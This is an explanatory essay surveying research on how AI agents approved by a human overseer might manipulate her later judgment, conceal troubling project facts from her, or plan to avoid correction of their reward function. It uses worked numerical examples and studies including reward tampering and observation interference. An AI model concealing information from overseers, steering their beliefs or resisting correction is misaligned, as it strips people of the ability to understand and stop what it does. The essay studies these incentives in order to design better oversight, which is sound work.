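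They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, so only fairly strong recommenders seem to have exploited their influence on users. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how much they do in reality.

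As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that a competitor received the benefit of each learner's investment. This brought cooperation close to the ordinary level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. Rotation did not noticeably reduce the changes in the news simulation, where the copies drifted apart and needed different recommendations. A company could rotate its agents among overseers, but this would not help if every agent made its overseer more lenient in the same way.

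The results imply that an approval scheme must do more than score each release separately. If a company keeps the kinds of agent whose releases have done well, it may come to favour agents that leave a lenient judge behind, even though none of them planned to. Training for a single round also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs.

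*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, proposes trying the prisoner's dilemma on large language models, but reports no results. The test was designed for learning algorithms, and a finished model needs to be told its goal. If this is done in a prompt, the result may depend on the wording. The author prefers to train the model further on its present reward alone, and would regard persistent cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But a model might cooperate because it imitates far-sighted people in its training data, or defect because the paper was in that data and it recognises the test.

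### How often to renew

Policy-level approval becomes more like act-level approval when the intervals between renewals are short. In the earlier example of gradual deletion, the agent could delete a tenth of the old records each month. The overseer's ideal share of records deleted started at 0.3, and each deletion raised it by 0.1. Suppose she now approves a policy for a fixed term and scores it by the share deleted when the term ends.

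| Renewal | Share deleted after one year | When the last records go |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1.0 | Month 10 |
| Every year | 0.3 | Month 37 |
| Never | 0.3 | Never |

With yearly renewal, the agent deletes three tenths and stops, but those deletions raise the overseer's ideal share to 0.6. The next policy takes the deleted share to 0.6 and her ideal to 0.9, and so on. Longer terms slow the drift because the score is updated less often, but each update still includes all the drift since the last one.

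Short terms can also hide harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but erodes users' trust later. A system scored only on today's clicks serves clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. A monthly overseer faces the same problem unless she counts effects beyond her own month. But a longer horizon also gives an agent time to use slower kinds of influence and benefit from them.

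Krueger and colleagues found that short intervals between rounds of selection among learners were worse, in a setting where the environment responded at every step. This is a reason for caution about selecting among agents frequently, but it is less informative about how often an overseer should reconsider her views. A company could renew her judgment every month and still compare agents by a standard it fixed years earlier.

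Real mistakes last longer when terms are long. A policy that already allows for new evidence, such as a year without requests for old records, reduces this problem. This only works if the agent can't produce the evidence itself by making old records so hard to find that people stop asking for them.

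## Can the earlier overseer favour manipulating the later one?

Under policy-level approval, the agent can't raise its score by changing the overseer's later opinion of its work. But the overseer still makes decisions later, and her earlier score reflects the consequences she expects them to have. If she expects one of those decisions to be bad, she may give a higher score to a policy that manipulates her later self into avoiding it than to an honest policy.

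Suppose the database agent's next job is to move all of a company's systems to the new database over a year. Halfway through, the overseer can stop the project. By her earlier judgment, the project is worth 10 if it continues and 2 if it stops. If the agent reports honestly on its progress, there is a 30% chance she will object to what she reads and stop the project, so honest reporting scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If the earlier overseer is sure that every objection would be mistaken, she scores a policy of concealing the troubling facts at 10 and prefers it. The later overseer, who reads the doctored report, would reject this method if she knew about it, so it is manipulation even though her earlier self approved it.

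Under act-level approval in advance, the agent has to ask before each act, so the person it would deceive also judges the proposal, and she will refuse if she understands it.

Some objections may be right, however. Suppose a share *r* of them are, and that continuing the project is then worth −20. Concealment scores

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × [10(1 − *r*) − 20*r*] = 10 − 9*r*,

which beats 7.6 only if *r* is below 4/15, or about 0.27. Overriding a mistaken objection gains 8 and overriding a correct one loses 22, and the threshold is 8/(8 + 22). The 30% chance of an objection affects how much she gains or loses by concealment, but not which policy wins.

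### An overseer who expects to learn

The score uses the earlier overseer's estimate of *r*. If she expects to learn a lot from the first six months, she may think half of her later objections will be right. She then scores concealment at 5.5 and rejects it. If she is overconfident and thinks only one objection in ten will be right, she scores it at 9.1 and approves it. If half are in fact right, she has approved a policy worth 5.5 when she could have had one worth 7.6. She may also never discover her mistake, because the agent hides the facts that would reveal it.

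A later overseer who reasons well and has the same values would stop the project only if she expected that to be better. Continuing after an objection is worth 10 − 30*r* on average, which is less than 2 when *r* is above 4/15, the same threshold as before. The earlier overseer therefore favours concealment only if she expects her later self to reason badly or to want different things. This is an instance of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a single rational decision maker worse off on average.

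Demski's *Policy Alignment* proposed judging an AI's conduct by a human's fixed beliefs. Wei Dai raised a related problem in the discussion under it, saying he was too unsure about what those beliefs should be to want an AI to use them uncritically. Demski replied that someone who recognises this kind of confusion already expects good arguments to change her mind. An AI that judged by her present beliefs would therefore change its behaviour when such arguments appeared, and might spend a lot of computing power looking for them. But Demski doubted that any fixed state of belief was good enough to lock in forever. An overseer's humility raises *r* only for the kinds of mistake she suspects she might be making.

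Even a humble overseer can favour a policy that conceals facts selectively. Suppose she expects half of her objections to be right, and the agent can check with 90% accuracy whether an objection would be right. Hiding the facts only when the check finds the objection mistaken scores 8.35, compared with 7.6 for a plain honest report. But the agent could instead report the facts together with the result of its check. If her later self trusts the check as much as her earlier self does, she will make the same decisions as she would under concealment, and this policy will also score 8.35. Concealment has an advantage only if she will come to distrust the check, and by then she may have good reasons to.

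### When her values will change

The later overseer may also object because her values have changed, for example if she now cares more about the staff who would lose their jobs. By her earlier values, every such objection is a mistake, so *r* is 0 no matter how humble the earlier overseer is about facts. The earlier overseer would disapprove of concealment only if her values included respect for her later ones.

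Carroll and colleagues examine how judging an AI system by a person's initial preferences affects its incentives. They define a standard as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that standard makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. They find that judging by initial preferences can create such incentives in two directions.

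The system may hold people to their old preferences. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If its developers then train it to satisfy those preferences over many conversations, it may encourage his unhealthy thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

The system may also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes being one and rates each step at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still get him to become a poet and then keep encouraging him to remain one. Carroll and colleagues note that one can easily construct cases where the person ends up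 arbitrarily unhappy with the result.

Their definition is broader than the control incentive used in causal influence diagrams. The assistant may gain nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry, which is a side effect of the career. But once he wants to quit, he will keep writing only if something changes his mind, so the assistant then has a reason to influence what he believes or wants. The examples prove that judging by initial preferences can favour influence, but they are too small and artificial to show how often it would.

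### Agents that plan around correction

Designers can also choose whether an agent takes later corrections into account when it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes this distinction among agents that evaluate plans with their current reward function. If somebody changes that function later, the agent's behaviour becomes inconsistent over time. For example, it may carry rocks to a goal area and then have to clear them away to make room for diamonds.

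A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) foresees such a change and has a reason to prevent it, which is why the paper's rock-gathering agent avoids its user. A "TI-ignoring" agent has no such reason, because it plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions, even though this may be false.

In the same grid, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, and passing the user corrects it to reward diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. But it doesn't protect the user's ability to correct it. According to the paper, the choice between this agent and one that plans around changes to its reward function depends on whether it matters more to let the user change the function or to protect it from accidents. The learning algorithm may also affect which kind of agent developers get.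 Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may produce agents that plan around them.

Even the TI-ignoring agent can have an incentive to tamper if certain assumptions fail. One assumption is that its reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

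An overseer who scores honest reporting at 7.6 is taking her later objections into account, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them if she thinks they will be mistaken. She could instead copy the TI-ignoring agent and score every policy as if nobody would ever stop the project. Honest reporting and concealment would then both score 10 − 9*r*, so the agent would gain nothing by concealing. But this score would leave out the main benefit of honest reports, which is that they let her stop a project that is going badly. If she expected all of her objections to be right, she would score the project at 1 and might never start it, although it is worth 7.6 with honest reports.

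### Hiding things from someone who shares your goals

An assistant may have reasons to withhold information even when nobody's values change. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the human it helps, although at first only the human knows them. In the paper, an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human more information.

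Sometimes the assistant does best by revealing everything. In one example, it installs the CUDA software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. The assistant therefore reveals its failures, unlike the agents in Lang and colleagues' study, which hid them to get better ratings. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the human responds in the best way.

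They also find three reasons why an assistant might interfere:

- **To pass on what it knows.** The human is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it has no way to tell her, it does best by hiding the incompatible versions.
- **To learn what she wants.** The human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it is built around graphics chips, because her choice will then reveal which type she prefers. It can use this knowledge when it chooses for her later.
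- **To prevent mistakes.** The human has to choose between two settings for a command, and she makes more errors when the options are close in value. The wrong setting is worth 0 and the right one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. In their model of human error, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

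In the first case, the answer depends on whether we consider the act or the policy. Hiding a version removes information from the list. But if the human knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions, she can tell from the shorter list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. But the human's policy may be implausible: in the second case, she would have to use her choice between two similar computers as a code for her preference about graphics chips.

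The first two reasons disappear if the human and the assistant can communicate freely and understand each other. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible, since messages take time and effort to read and people may misunderstand them. They say "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form beliefs that are right on average.

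A well-meaning earlier overseer could approve all three kinds of interference. Her later self would probably be glad of the filtered list and the summary, so they would not count as manipulation, but she might well object to the disguised computer because the assistant has misled her about what she is choosing.

How much an assistant should hide depends on how well the human decides. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. She could see one number for each product, and the assistant could see the other number for two of them. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her no choice. When she chose more reliably, hiding that many wasted too much of what she knew. An earlier overseer who underestimates how well her later self will choose could therefore approve a policy that makes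 the decision for her, sincerely believing that it helps.

### Approving only policies that keep her informed

The earlier overseer could refuse to approve any policy that keeps relevant facts from her later self. In the project example, this rule leaves her at most 2.4 worse off, if every objection is mistaken, and up to 6.6 better off, if every objection is right. It is therefore a good precaution if she is unsure about *r*. She could instead add a bonus for being informed. A bonus of 2.5 would be enough in this example, but it would have to be more than 24 if the stakes were ten times higher. The rule doesn't need to be adjusted for the stakes, although she also loses more from it when they are high.

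"Informed" is hard to define. If the agent had to pass on everything it could, it couldn't filter a list or offer a summary, and she would have to search through long logs for the facts that matter. Even Emmons and colleagues' policy-level definition is very demanding. An assistant that knows a door is locked could show the human this by trying to open it, so under this definition, not trying counts as interference. A more practical rule would require the agent to report anything that might lead her to stop the project. To follow this rule, the agent has to predict what she would object to, and it would need the same knowledge to conceal things from her.

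Demski hopes his proposal would make an AI more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI that has learned a person's values may resist her if it is confident she is opposing a good plan irrationally. An AI that also judges by her beliefs might think its plan is good but still think she wants it to accept correction on principle. He adds that it "isn't guaranteed to think that", and it won't if the overseer would sincerely prefer concealment. He suggests a strong bias towards corrigibility, so that the AI needs a lot of evidence before deciding that people don't want to be able to correct it in a particular case.

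This bias would help most when the agent is unsure what the overseer thinks. Suppose the agent sees an 80% chance that she expects one objection in ten to be right and a 20% chance that she expects half to be right. Concealment then has an expected score of 0.8 × 9.1 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 8.38, so an unbiased agent conceals. An agent that has to be 99% sure of her approval before it conceals anything will report instead. If she has plainly said that she prefers concealment, the bias makes no difference.

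Rohin Shah was less concerned about corrigibility in theory. He thought it was an easier target than learning the right values, but that an aligned AI didn't have to be corrigible. But he worried about an AI that wins approval by explaining its plans, because it would be aligned to something it could manipulate. The same worry applies to keeping the later overseer informed, since the agent still decides how to present the facts.

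### Leaving her beliefs out of the score

The path-specific objectives proposed by Farquhar and colleagues would remove the incentive in another way, by scoring each act as if the later overseer's beliefs had developed by default. The agent maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*_ā),

where *a* is its act and *Z*_ā is what she would have believed after some default act ā.

Suppose the overseer hears about problems only if the agent writes a report, and writing one carries a penalty of 0.1. Suppose also that her earlier self expects one objection in ten to be right. The table compares four ways of scoring the agent's options.

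| Method of scoring | Report | Stay silent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast her later objections | 7.5 | 9.1 | Stays silent |
| Assume nobody will stop the project | 9.0 | 9.1 | Stays silent |
| Assume she reads an honest report in either case | 7.5 | 7.6 | Stays silent |
| Forecast her objections and forbid silence | 7.5 | Not allowed | Reports |

The third row shows the path-specific score, with an honest report as the default. The agent stays silent to save the effort of writing, not to keep her ignorant. But she still hears nothing and can't stop the project, just as if the agent had meant to deceive her.

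Because the agent is indifferent, a small bonus is enough to make it honest. Under the path-specific score, a bonus of 0.2 for filing a report gets the agent to write one, while under the ordinary score in the first row the bonus would have to exceed 1.6. However, the agent would earn the bonus whether or not she understood the report, so it would have no reason to write clearly.

The method works better when the facts reach the overseer automatically and the agent would have to make an effort to falsify them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type a full command before deleting their files prevents accidents but not sabotage, while a secret password prevents both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are safe from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate interference. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's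 political beliefs may be fairly robust in this sense, because people encounter many different influences and can think critically about them. An overseer's beliefs about a project are much less robust if everything she knows about it comes from the agent.

Designers also need to estimate what she would have believed by default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate her beliefs under a trusted policy. Failing that, designers can use a rule for how such beliefs usually develop, or assume her beliefs don't change. Experiments alone generally can't establish effects of this kind over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further causal assumptions. Beliefs are also hard to observe.

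As Farquhar and colleagues say, deciding which parts of the world to protect in this way is a complicated ethical question. An overseer might want the agent to correct her mistakes about the project but have no incentive to change her values. She could leave only the effects on her values out of the score. The agent would then have a reason to give her useful facts, but also to hide facts whenever her earlier self expected her to misuse them.
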